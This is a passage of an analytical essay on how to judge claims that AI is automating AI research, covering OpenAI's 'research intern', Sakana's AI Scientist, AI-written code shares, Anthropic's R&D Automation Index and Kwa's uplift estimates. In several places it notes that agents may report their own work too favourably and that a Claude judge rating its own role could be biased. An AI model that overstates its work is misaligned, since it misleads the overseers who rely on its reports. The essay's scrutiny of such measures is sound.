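OpenAI used a more modest title, "intern", for a planned system much closer to AI research. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that the researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

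On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined an intern by capability, as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition is easier to meet than the word "intern" suggests. It leaves out vague problems, which human interns often get, and sets no success rate. METR's later estimate of a 27-hour time horizon, a little over three working days, makes the claim plausible, but only for checkable tasks and at a 50% success rate.

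Most of the evidence OpenAI published was about adoption. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That is 24.8 hours, which one agent per researcher running around the clock would almost account for. An hour of an agent's time may also be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

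OpenAI included some evidence about ability. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits the phrase "under human direction", but such tasks take at most one working day, and the definition includes tasks of several days. The analysis also left out cases where the classifier's result was uncertain, and these may be disproportionately messy.

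There were also hints of impact. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power. Researchers were also asking for less technical help in one of the main support channels, and one team had stopped holding help sessions because few people came. The drop in requests is useful evidence because nobody was trying to improve that measure. It suggests that agents have taken over some of the support work, but it doesn't show how much faster research went as a result. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

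Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. The complaint is fair, but I think a bigger problem is that the evidence did not match the definition. Even an outside auditor could not have told from the same usage data whether the system could do a few days' research.

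The title "intern" may also understate the system's importance. People expect little of an intern, and a company can supervise only a limited number of them, but OpenAI can run thousands of copies of its system at once, at any hour. Even if each copy is only as good as an intern, together they could matter more to the lab than one excellent researcher.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI made a more ambitious claim in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and colleagues, presented a system for "fully automatic scientific discovery". Given starting code in one of three areas of machine learning, the system proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results, for less than $15 per paper. According to the abstract, it could produce papers that the team's own automated reviewer judged good enough for a top machine learning conference.

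The claim about what the system "can produce" described its best papers. The automated reviewer gave papers from the best-performing model an average of roughly 4 out of 10, where 6 was a weak recommendation to accept, so the typical paper would have been rejected. The team acknowledged that the system sometimes implemented its ideas wrongly or misread its own results, and they advised readers to treat the papers as hints for further work and not to take the findings at face value.

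Sakana later submitted three papers generated by a second version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' agreement (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). Human reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was a real achievement, and human review is a stronger test than automated review. But workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and the team judged that none met the main conference's standard.

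Both systems are old now, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models went considerably further. Sakana's evaluation, like more recent launches, measured success by finished papers. A scientist's job is to find things out, though, and reviewers can approve a paper that nobody ends up using.

### Evidence that would justify a job title

To show that a system can do a job, a developer would need to test it on the range of tasks the job involves, rather than select examples of its successes. For AI research, the developer could take Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks, draw real examples of each from recent projects, and publish the failures and human interventions along with the successes. It should also test whether users can predict which tasks the system will fail. A system that does 70% of the tasks and fails predictably is easier to use than one that does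 80% but fails at random.

Revenue is a good first measure of adoption, because customers who keep paying after a trial presumably find the product useful. But judging the claim that a system works as an engineer also requires knowing what share of a customer's engineering work the team hands over to it, measured in the hours people would have needed, and how much of the result the team keeps. Cognition's count of merged pull requests partly measures how much is kept, but doesn't measure the share handed over.

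Testing the claim that a system adds a worker's output requires comparing teams that have it with similar teams that don't. The comparison should measure finished features, defects or research results, because an agent can increase the number of pull requests without improving any of those. In a research lab, both groups would also need the same computing budget, or gains from extra chips could be mistaken for gains from the system. Such experiments are difficult once everyone has the tool, but a company can run one during a staggered rollout. For example, a bank with 14,000 engineers could give the agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams three months before the rest.

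## Figures for the share of work done by AI

AI companies more often publish the share of their work that AI does, especially the share of their code it writes, than comparisons of teams with and without an agent, which are rare. The best-known figure is 90% of code, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once forecast, and several companies now report figures close to that. Since September 2026, Anthropic has also published a broader figure, the share of its AI R&D in which its model Claude "leads".

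### What goes into a share of code

A share of code is the fraction of a stated body of code that someone attributes to AI:

share of code = lines attributed to AI / all lines in that body of code

The share of a research lab's code written by AI can depend heavily on which code is counted. Merged code goes into a shared codebase, usually after review, and other people then depend on it. Researchers also write scripts, for instance to launch an experiment or plot its results, which they may run once and throw away. Nobody has to maintain these scripts, so there is less reason to worry about letting AI write them.

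A hypothetical lab merges 1 million lines of code in a quarter, of which AI wrote 50% (500,000). It also runs 4 million lines of scripts, of which AI wrote 95% (3.8 million). The lab can accurately report that AI writes 50% of its code, counting only merged lines, or 86%, counting scripts as well (4.3 million of 5 million lines). The 50% figure better indicates how far engineers trust AI with code they will have to maintain, and the 86% figure better indicates who writes the code for experiments. If one lab published the first figure and an identical lab published the second, readers would probably think the second lab was far ahead.

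Companies can also choose what counts as written by AI. An autocomplete tool may finish a line that an engineer has begun, while an agent may write a whole file from a one-sentence request. If an engineer asks an agent for 100 lines and then rewrites 40 of them, a company that labels whole changes would credit AI with all 100 lines, and a company that tracks each line would credit it with 60. Companies can label code automatically from their coding tools' records, but this may miss code that someone pastes in from a chat window. They can instead ask people for estimates, which depend on memory and on what each person thinks "written by AI" means.

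### Google's figure

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said on April 22, 2026, that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. The figure counts new code that AI generated and an engineer approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

The 75% figure covers only new code, not the enormous codebase Google already had. It also includes code for Search, Maps and much else that has little to do with building AI models, so the share for AI R&D alone could be higher or lower.

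The rise from 50% to 75% also doesn't show how much of people's coding AI took over. It means that AI went from writing one line for every human line to writing three. Suppose that Google's engineers and AI each wrote 50 lines in the fall. If the total stayed at 100 lines, the engineers would be writing 25 by April, and AI would have taken over half of their remaining coding. AI's share would also reach 75% if the engineers still wrote 50 lines and AI wrote 150, but then AI would have taken over none of their coding.

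### Anthropic's two figures

Anthropic has given two figures for the share of its code that Claude writes, which differ mainly because they cover different bodies of code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more. Press coverage of the report used both figures, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

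According to a footnote in the report, the figures differ because the leaders' figure is an estimate that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% is a measurement of lines merged to production. Scripts could easily account for the difference. For example, if a lab produced two lines of scripts for every merged line, and Claude wrote 95% of the script lines and 80% of the merged lines, its overall share would be 90%.

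The footnote also gives two reasons why 80% may be too low even for merged code. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include auto-generated code, which ordinary software produces. Suppose that, of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, ordinary software generated eight and people wrote 12. Claude's share of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote would be 87% (80/92). The remaining 20% of merged code is therefore not all written by Anthropic's staff.

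Merging used to be good evidence that a person had read the code and found it acceptable, but that is less certain when AI also helps with the review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is evidence that the reviewer helps, but the other two thirds would have got past both the engineers and Claude. Because the test used known bugs, it also does not show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

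### A share of 100%, and some surveys

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the clearest first-hand figure from OpenAI, though it covers only one product. It describes a team that spent five months building internal software in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The team had chosen this as a constraint, so the 100% share doesn't show whether Codex was excellent or barely adequate. It is more informative that the product has daily users inside the company and some testers outside it, which shows that agents can write a working product while people direct them. For its research as a whole, OpenAI lists lines of code changed among the outputs in its November 2026 report, which is a different quantity from AI's share of those lines.

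EconoTimes compares Google's figure with two industry surveys, one by the code-checking company Sonar and one by Hanover Research for the software company New Relic. The six figures below all appear to measure the same thing.

| Figure | Body of code | What counts as AI's | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 75% (April 2026) | New code | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | Company statement |
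| Anthropic: over 80% (May 2026) | Lines merged to production | Lines attributed to Claude | Automatic attribution, with gaps |
| Anthropic's leaders: 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments | Code written by Claude | Estimate |
| OpenAI: 100% (February 2026) | One internal product | Code written by Codex | The team's own rule |
| Sonar: 42% on average (2025) | Code that respondents committed or contributed | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | 979 people's estimates |
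| New Relic: 51–75%, according to 67% of respondents (2026) | An organization's weekly code output | Code that AI generated or significantly refactored | 200 managers' estimates |

EconoTimes warns that averaging such percentages would not produce an industrywide share. Both surveys probably give too high a figure for the industry, because everyone in Sonar's had used AI at work in the preceding year and New Relic's drew on larger companies that had adopted it for software engineering. "Significantly assisted" is also a broad category that could include a function a person wrote after a long discussion with a chatbot, whereas Anthropic's method might attribute that function to the person.

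### From a share of lines to work saved

If AI writes 90% of a lab's code, people write the other tenth. That would make the lab ten times as productive only if people would otherwise have written all of AI's lines themselves.

In a second invented lab, engineers wrote 500,000 lines of code a quarter before they had AI and still do. AI now adds 4.5 million lines of little value, such as redundant tests and unused dashboards. AI's share is 90% (4.5 million of 5 million lines), but it has saved the engineers no work. If they have to review the extra code, they are worse off than before.

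Most real cases will lie somewhere between these two. Let *s* be AI's share of the lines, and let *v* be the value of an average AI line compared with a line written by a person. If people write as many lines as they did before, the lab's useful output is now

1 + v × s / (1 − s)

times what it was. At a 90% share, *s* / (1 − *s*) is 9. If AI's lines are as valuable as people's, output is ten times as high, and if they are worthless, it has not changed. If they are worth a tenth as much, output is 1.9 times as high.

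A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, includes a guess in this range: engineers' productivity boost would be less than 2x even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because "AI allows people to cheaply generate lots of very low value code". A reader found this surprising because the post proposed counting only code committed to relevant repositories. In the formula above, a gain of less than 2x requires AI's lines to be worth less than a ninth as much as people's, which does seem low for code that has passed review. But engineers who direct agents all day write less code themselves. If they wrote half as much as before, the gain would be below 2x if AI's lines were worth less than a third as much as people's, which is easier to believe.

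In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done. If the same proportion applied to merged code, and Claude wrote 80 of every 100 lines, about 58 of its lines would have replaced human work and 22 would be extra. Extra work can still be valuable, and Anthropic's examples from 2026 include exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. But it adds to output without saving anyone's time, so AI's share of code is a poor measure of time saved.

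The share of code written by AI can also understate how much AI helps. In the same survey, staff said they used Claude most often to fix errors and understand the codebase. An engineer might spend a morning with Claude tracing a bug and end up changing one line, or learn how an unfamiliar program works without writing anything. A team in which AI writes 30% of the code could therefore be saving more time than one in which it writes 80%.

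### How the R&D Automation Index works

Anthropic's newer measure covers all of AI R&D, including work other than coding. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, proposes that each lab track how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It appeared days after Amodei called for leading labs to coordinate on slowing down. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's aim of narrowing the gap between what the labs know and what the public knows.

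The first of the three measures is the R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It grouped these tasks into a hierarchy with 542 entries, of which 378 are the most specific categories. On average, each specific category has about 40 sampled tasks.
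3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, gave each kind of task an automation level from AL0 to AL5.

The levels come from the scale Epoch AI published in June with its list of AI R&D tasks. They resemble the car industry's levels for self-driving.

| Level | Meaning on Epoch AI's scale | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
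|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | Under 10% for AL0, AL1 and AL2 combined |
| AL1: marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking things up or polishing text | |
| AL2: assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| AL3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | Between 64% and 74% |
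| AL4: leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| AL5: autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | None |

Anthropic reported the 26% figure, and also that none of the work was at AL5 and over 90% was at AL3 or above. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction. In February 2026, Claude led on less than 1% of the work.

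### What "leads" means

On Epoch AI's scale, AI can lead a task even if a person chose the task, monitors the work and can reject the result. A person who leads a research project normally decides what it is about, so AI's role is more like a good contractor's than a laboratory head's. Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

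Wheatley describes the worry behind the measure as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Some tasks on Epoch AI's list involve these decisions, such as whether to scale up a new recipe for the later stages of a model's training. But the 26% is a total for all kinds of work, and Claude could reach it by leading only on tasks like fixing bugs and running evaluations. Models did poorly at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*, so it would be rash to assume that the 26% includes much direction-setting.

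OpenAI has published a stricter figure, which counts only tasks that its agents complete without human intervention. A task in which a researcher had to correct an agent twice would not count, but it could still qualify as AL4 in Anthropic's figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An overall average would not show how widely the estimates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

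### How much the 26% depends on the method

A scale with a few broad levels can turn a steady improvement into a sudden jump, so the growth from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a modest change in AI's role. Suppose that 100 tasks were spread evenly between the bottom of AL3 and the bottom of AL4 in February, so that AI led on none of them. If AI's role in every task then grew by about a quarter of a level, 26 tasks would reach AL4. If most of the remaining tasks are just below AL4, another modest improvement could push the figure above 50%.

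The February figure has another weakness. Anthropic drew its list of tasks from July's records, so the comparison presumably applies that list to February's work. The list would omit tasks that staff had stopped doing by July. It might also include tasks that became worthwhile only once AI could do most of them, which would inflate the growth.

How the tasks are weighted matters even more. "26% of the work" could mean 26% of the categories, the individual tasks or the hours. A lab might have 100 categories of task, with AI leading on 26. If each of those 26 takes two hours a week and each of the others takes ten, AI leads on 7% of the hours (52/792). If those times are swapped, it leads on 64% (260/408). Once AI leads on a task, people spend less time on it, so weighting by the hours people work today would shrink AI's share as automation succeeded. Estimates of how long each task would take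 without AI would make better weights, but they are harder to get.

The number of categories can also change the result. When Epoch AI made its list, it tried to split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at different times. If Anthropic divided "write experiment code" into ten narrower tasks and left "choose the next experiment" whole, a count of categories would rise even though nobody's work had changed.

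### Claude as the judge of its own role

Claude both investigated the tasks and rated them, so the ratings may be biased in its favor. Even Epoch AI's ratings, which people made, are "quite subjective" by its own description. Judges also have plenty of discretion in choosing between AL3 ("large chunks") and AL4 ("most of the task").

Some evidence suggests that Claude does not abuse this freedom. In Anthropic's experiment on research detours, the Claude judge did not simply favor Claude's suggestions. In the Index, the judge found no autonomous tasks and, in February, hardly any that AI led. A judge biased in Claude's favor would have credited AI with more of the work.

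The records the judge relies on are a bigger concern. Agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, but a researcher may settle the week's most important question while walking to lunch. That decision might appear in the records as one line ("let's go with the second option") above 2,000 lines of an agent's work, so even an impartial judge could overstate AI's role.

Agents may also describe their own work too favorably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports early results from a test in which models try to discover a new machine learning technique. The models tried to match the improvement achieved in a recent human-written paper they had never seen, on a method by which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement, despite using thousands of dollars'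 worth of computing. If agents' reports at Anthropic are also too favorable, the error would carry over into the ratings.

A simple check would be to ask the people who did a few hundred of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and then to publish how often the ratings agreed. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the Index as a prototype and that comparisons between labs still lack common methods and independent verification. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which would be enough to run this check. For now, outsiders depend on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

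### Adoption and what it implies

Shares of code and the Index both measure adoption, meaning who or what did the work. The Index also measures how closely people supervised it. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) points out that the Index figures do not compare AI's performance with that of human researchers. The figures also do not show how much less the lab would achieve without AI. A commenter on another Redwood Research post called the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. If AI made code easier to produce and a lab responded by running ten times as many minor experiments, the lab would report a higher share even if it learned little from them.

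High shares do not show that a lab could manage without people, either. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI R&D at the leading company as fully automated if the company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra compares this with farming, where people have many more machines than a thousand years ago, but output would still fall by 100% if nobody operated them. An index of farm work could correctly rate machines as doing most of the plowing and harvesting. Similarly, AI could lead on every task at a lab and the lab's work could still stop without its staff, because at AL4 each task begins with a person's request.

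The figures are more useful as trends than as levels. If a company keeps its method the same, a constant error in attribution or rating will affect the level more than the direction. The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months, and gaps in the company's attribution system could not plausibly explain such a large change.

As a share approaches 100%, it rises only slightly even when AI's output grows a lot relative to people's. If the share rises from 90% to 95%, for example, AI has gone from writing nine lines for every human line to writing 19. Measures of volume do not have this upper limit. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that use of Codex was nearly universal within OpenAI, so the share of staff who use it can hardly grow. Yet the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times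 as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Token counts also rise when an agent writes unnecessary text or fails and tries again, so useful work may have grown much less than 50-fold.

Heavy use also sets a lower bound on how useful AI is, at least when people are free to choose. An engineer who could write a piece of code herself but keeps AI's version presumably thinks it was worth the trouble of requesting and checking. If thousands of engineers make that choice for most of their code, the tools are unlikely to be worthless. But the bound may be quite low. Staff at an AI company usually don't pay for the computing they use, so they have reason to use an agent whenever it saves them any effort, even if the computing costs the company more than that effort is worth. They may also be wrong about how much effort it saves.

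Pressure on staff to use AI weakens even this inference. If managers set targets for AI use or consider it in performance reviews, an engineer who could make a two-line fix in a minute may hand it to an agent and wait five minutes. The company's share of AI-written code would rise while its engineers slowed down. Lopopolo's team shows how much a rule alone can change the share. Anthropic says that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. But staff can feel pressure without any formal reward, particularly at a company that sells the tool and whose leaders quote the share in public. Companies could make the published share more informative by disclosing any targets for AI use and reporting the share separately for teams without them.

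## From more code to more research output

AI's share of a lab's code does not show whether the lab produces more code than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as they had before AI agents arrived. This is closer to a claim about impact, because it compares work with AI to work without it. But a research lab's output is better AI systems and knowledge of how to build them, and code is only one input to that. Anthropic said the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, but did not estimate by how much.

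### What grew eightfold

Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and as 2021–2025 in another. Code per engineer stayed level from 2021 through 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same result. But by the last quarter of 2025, it had reached 2.5 times that level, according to Kwa. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so 8 times the baseline would be somewhat more than 8 times the 2024 level.

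Anthropic also attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", although the figure is a mean. Suppose ten engineers each used to merge 100 lines a day. If nine of them now merge 200 lines and the tenth merges 6,200, the mean has risen eightfold while the typical engineer's output has only doubled. The contributors are also not necessarily engineers or researchers, because Anthropic counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. Code for its commercial products presumably counts as much as code for training models.

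The eightfold increase in merged code provides a check on Claude's 80% share. If engineers used to merge one unit of code and now merge eight, the 20% that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude comes to 1.6 units, which is 60% more than people used to write in total. People are unlikely to write more code by hand now than before they had agents, especially since one employee whom Anthropic quotes had written none for about five months. Much of the 1.6 is probably auto-generated code or Claude's work that the attribution system missed. The software company Honeycomb found a gap of this kind in its own records, where one of the heaviest users of Claude Code had no commits (saved sets of changes) attributed to AI. If Anthropic's staff now write half as much by hand as they used to, they write about 6% of merged code (0.5/8).

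Anthropic has also grown quickly, so many of today's contributors were not there in 2024. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by following the same employees over time, and found that output rose as they adopted AI tools. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, it compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters went on to add much more code. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code the same person had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. The timing of adoption was not random, so some engineers may have started using agents when they had a lot of code to write. Still, the increase in code is probably not just a result of hiring different people.

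### Amdahl's law and extra code

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and AI lets her write 8 times as much code per hour. If every project needs the same code and the same other work as before, a project that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 6.25 hours of coding. She finishes projects 1.78 times as fast (100/56.25). In general, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

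Here β is the share of her time she spent coding before AI, and *g* is the *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. However large *g* becomes, her overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − β), which is 2 if she spent half her time coding.

But a researcher who finishes 1.78 times as many projects, with the same amount of code in each, writes only 1.78 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much, so the amount of code per project must have risen. The extra code may help researchers run more thorough experiments or build tools that save time elsewhere, or much of it may contribute little. Estimates of the eightfold increase's value depend mainly on which explanation is closer to the truth.

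### Kwa's estimate

In July 2026 Kwa published an analysis that starts from the first explanation. It is a personal view, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. Kwa wanted to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which all of a researcher's activities would have to speed up to match the benefit of AI. A researcher uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher think, write, code and talk twice as fast.

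To get from code to research, Kwa used a production function, a formula economists use to relate the quantities of inputs to total output. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *q_n* is the quantity of code, and *q_o* is the quantity of everything else researchers produce, such as ideas and written results. β is again the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that AI does nothing for the other work, so *q_o* stays the same while code grows by a factor *M*. Researcher uplift, *U*, is output with AI divided by output without it, so *q_o* cancels out:

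U = (M × q_n)^β × q_o^(1−β) / (q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)) = M^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is √8, or about 2.83. Extra code always helps in this model, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of code raises research output by 41%, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

Kwa chose a β of 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people found reasonable when asked, and acknowledged that a fuller analysis should vary it. With a β of 0.3, meaning that researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, uplift would be 1.87, and with a β of 0.7 it would be 4.29. Uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of their time, because the cube root of 8 is 2. So the conclusion that AI has more than doubled researchers' output depends on an informal survey about how much of their time went to coding before AI.

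### Letting code replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily code can substitute for other work. Kwa relaxed this with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If both quantities equal 1 before AI, it is

Y = (β × q_n^ρ + (1 − β) × q_o^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. As σ rises further, researchers can more easily make up for a lack of one with more of the other.

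Kwa assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. This leads to two equations:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β))^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published *M* but not the coding uplift *g*. For a given σ, the two equations can be solved for both *g* and *U*. These are some of Kwa's results for *M* = 8 and β = 0.5:

| σ | Coding uplift (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
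|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Researcher uplift hardly changes from row to row, even though researchers would divide their time very differently. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing 8 times as much code would then require an enormous speedup in coding, and the time saved lets researchers do much more of the other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so each hour of coding needs to be only four or five times as productive. The extra code is more valuable in this case, but the coding speedup is smaller, and the two effects roughly cancel.

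They cancel so closely partly by luck. Kwa shows that the estimate is least sensitive to σ when *M* is near 7.4 (*e* squared), and the value here, 8, is close to that. If code had grown 20-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 for σ = 0.5 and 6.0 for σ = 2. If Anthropic's code output keeps rising, the method will become less precise.

The first row is impossible under Amdahl's law. If other work is a strict bottleneck, code is useful only in proportion to it. Even with instant coding, researchers could at most double the other work by giving it all their time, so they would have no reason to write more than 1/(1 − β) = 2 times as much code. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they would mean coding had become more than 23 times as fast and Anthropic staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

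This inference depends on the assumption that researchers use their time well. Someone already confident that judgment and computing power are strict bottlenecks could instead conclude that most of the new code is not worth writing. The growth in code is not enough to determine which conclusion is right.

### Whether a new line is worth an old one

In the basic model, every line of code is equally valuable. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting tool, more than high-stakes code, such as the program that runs a large training job. Kwa built a version with both kinds, in which the uplift on high-stakes code is the cube root of the uplift on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold increase implies an uplift of about 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code. Researcher uplift is then 2.49, and it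 ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits Kwa considers plausible.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job, by adding unnecessary checks, comments and tests. Kwa's best experimental evidence on this came from METR's 2025 trial, which is better known for finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. Ten developers in the trial added 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. With only ten people, the true factor could easily be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57, and the AI models they used are now old. If 1.83 were right for Anthropic, an eightfold increase in lines would mean a 4.4-fold increase in what the code does, and the model with two kinds of code would give a researcher uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

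Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier to Kwa. This is a good argument that the models did not change much, but a weaker one that people kept reviewing code as carefully, because an engineer who merges 8 times as much code has less time to read each change and ask for a shorter one.

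A lab could measure verbosity fairly easily. It could take samples of old human-written code and new AI-written code, have a model remove as many lines as possible from each without changing what the programs do, and compare how much each sample shrinks.

Even concise code may not be worth much. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to generate a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for watching long-running agents, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Nobody would have written these by hand. Kwa offers a lower bound on their value. If a researcher spends an hour with AI making something that would have taken 25 hours by hand, and could have spent that hour on core work, they must think the result is worth at least an hour of core work, which is 4% of the value of 25 hours of core coding. Most of the new lines could still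 be nearly worthless.

Some people may not be weighing up whether coding with agents is a good use of their time. Kwa notes that it is often more fun than coding used to be, so researchers may do more of it than is good for their research. Company policy and convenience could have the same effect. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article on the study by Wilmers and colleagues, quotes an employee who described "eternal pressure" at the company to work quickly and to give every task to Claude.

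Changes in who contributes could make the eightfold figure too low or too high. If salespeople have started merging small changes, they probably lower the average, so the increase among engineers is larger than eightfold. If occasional contributors have stopped, the average has risen without anyone writing more. Kwa considers the second possibility unlikely.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, wrote in comments on a draft that a doubling of researcher output was plausible but that Kwa had drawn too strong a conclusion from one metric. Rush suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and then, Rush wrote, "the argument falls apart". With β = 0.5, that increase would imply a researcher uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about which people the figure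 covers.

Kwa still thinks that uplift from coding agents alone is probably over 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. In the simple model, uplift falls below 2 only if the code is worth less than half of what the line count suggests. The estimate may also be too low, for two reasons. First, the model counts only AI's help with code, and if AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Second, the eightfold figure is an average for a quarter in which output was rising fast, so by the end of June the increase may have been more than tenfold.

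The two positions are closer than they sound. Both accept that AI has made Anthropic's researchers considerably more productive. Discounting the code threefold lowers the estimate only from 2.8 to 1.6, and both figures are far below 8.

### Evidence from 718 firms

Kwa's model assumes a relationship between code and output, but in ordinary software companies economists can observe both. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

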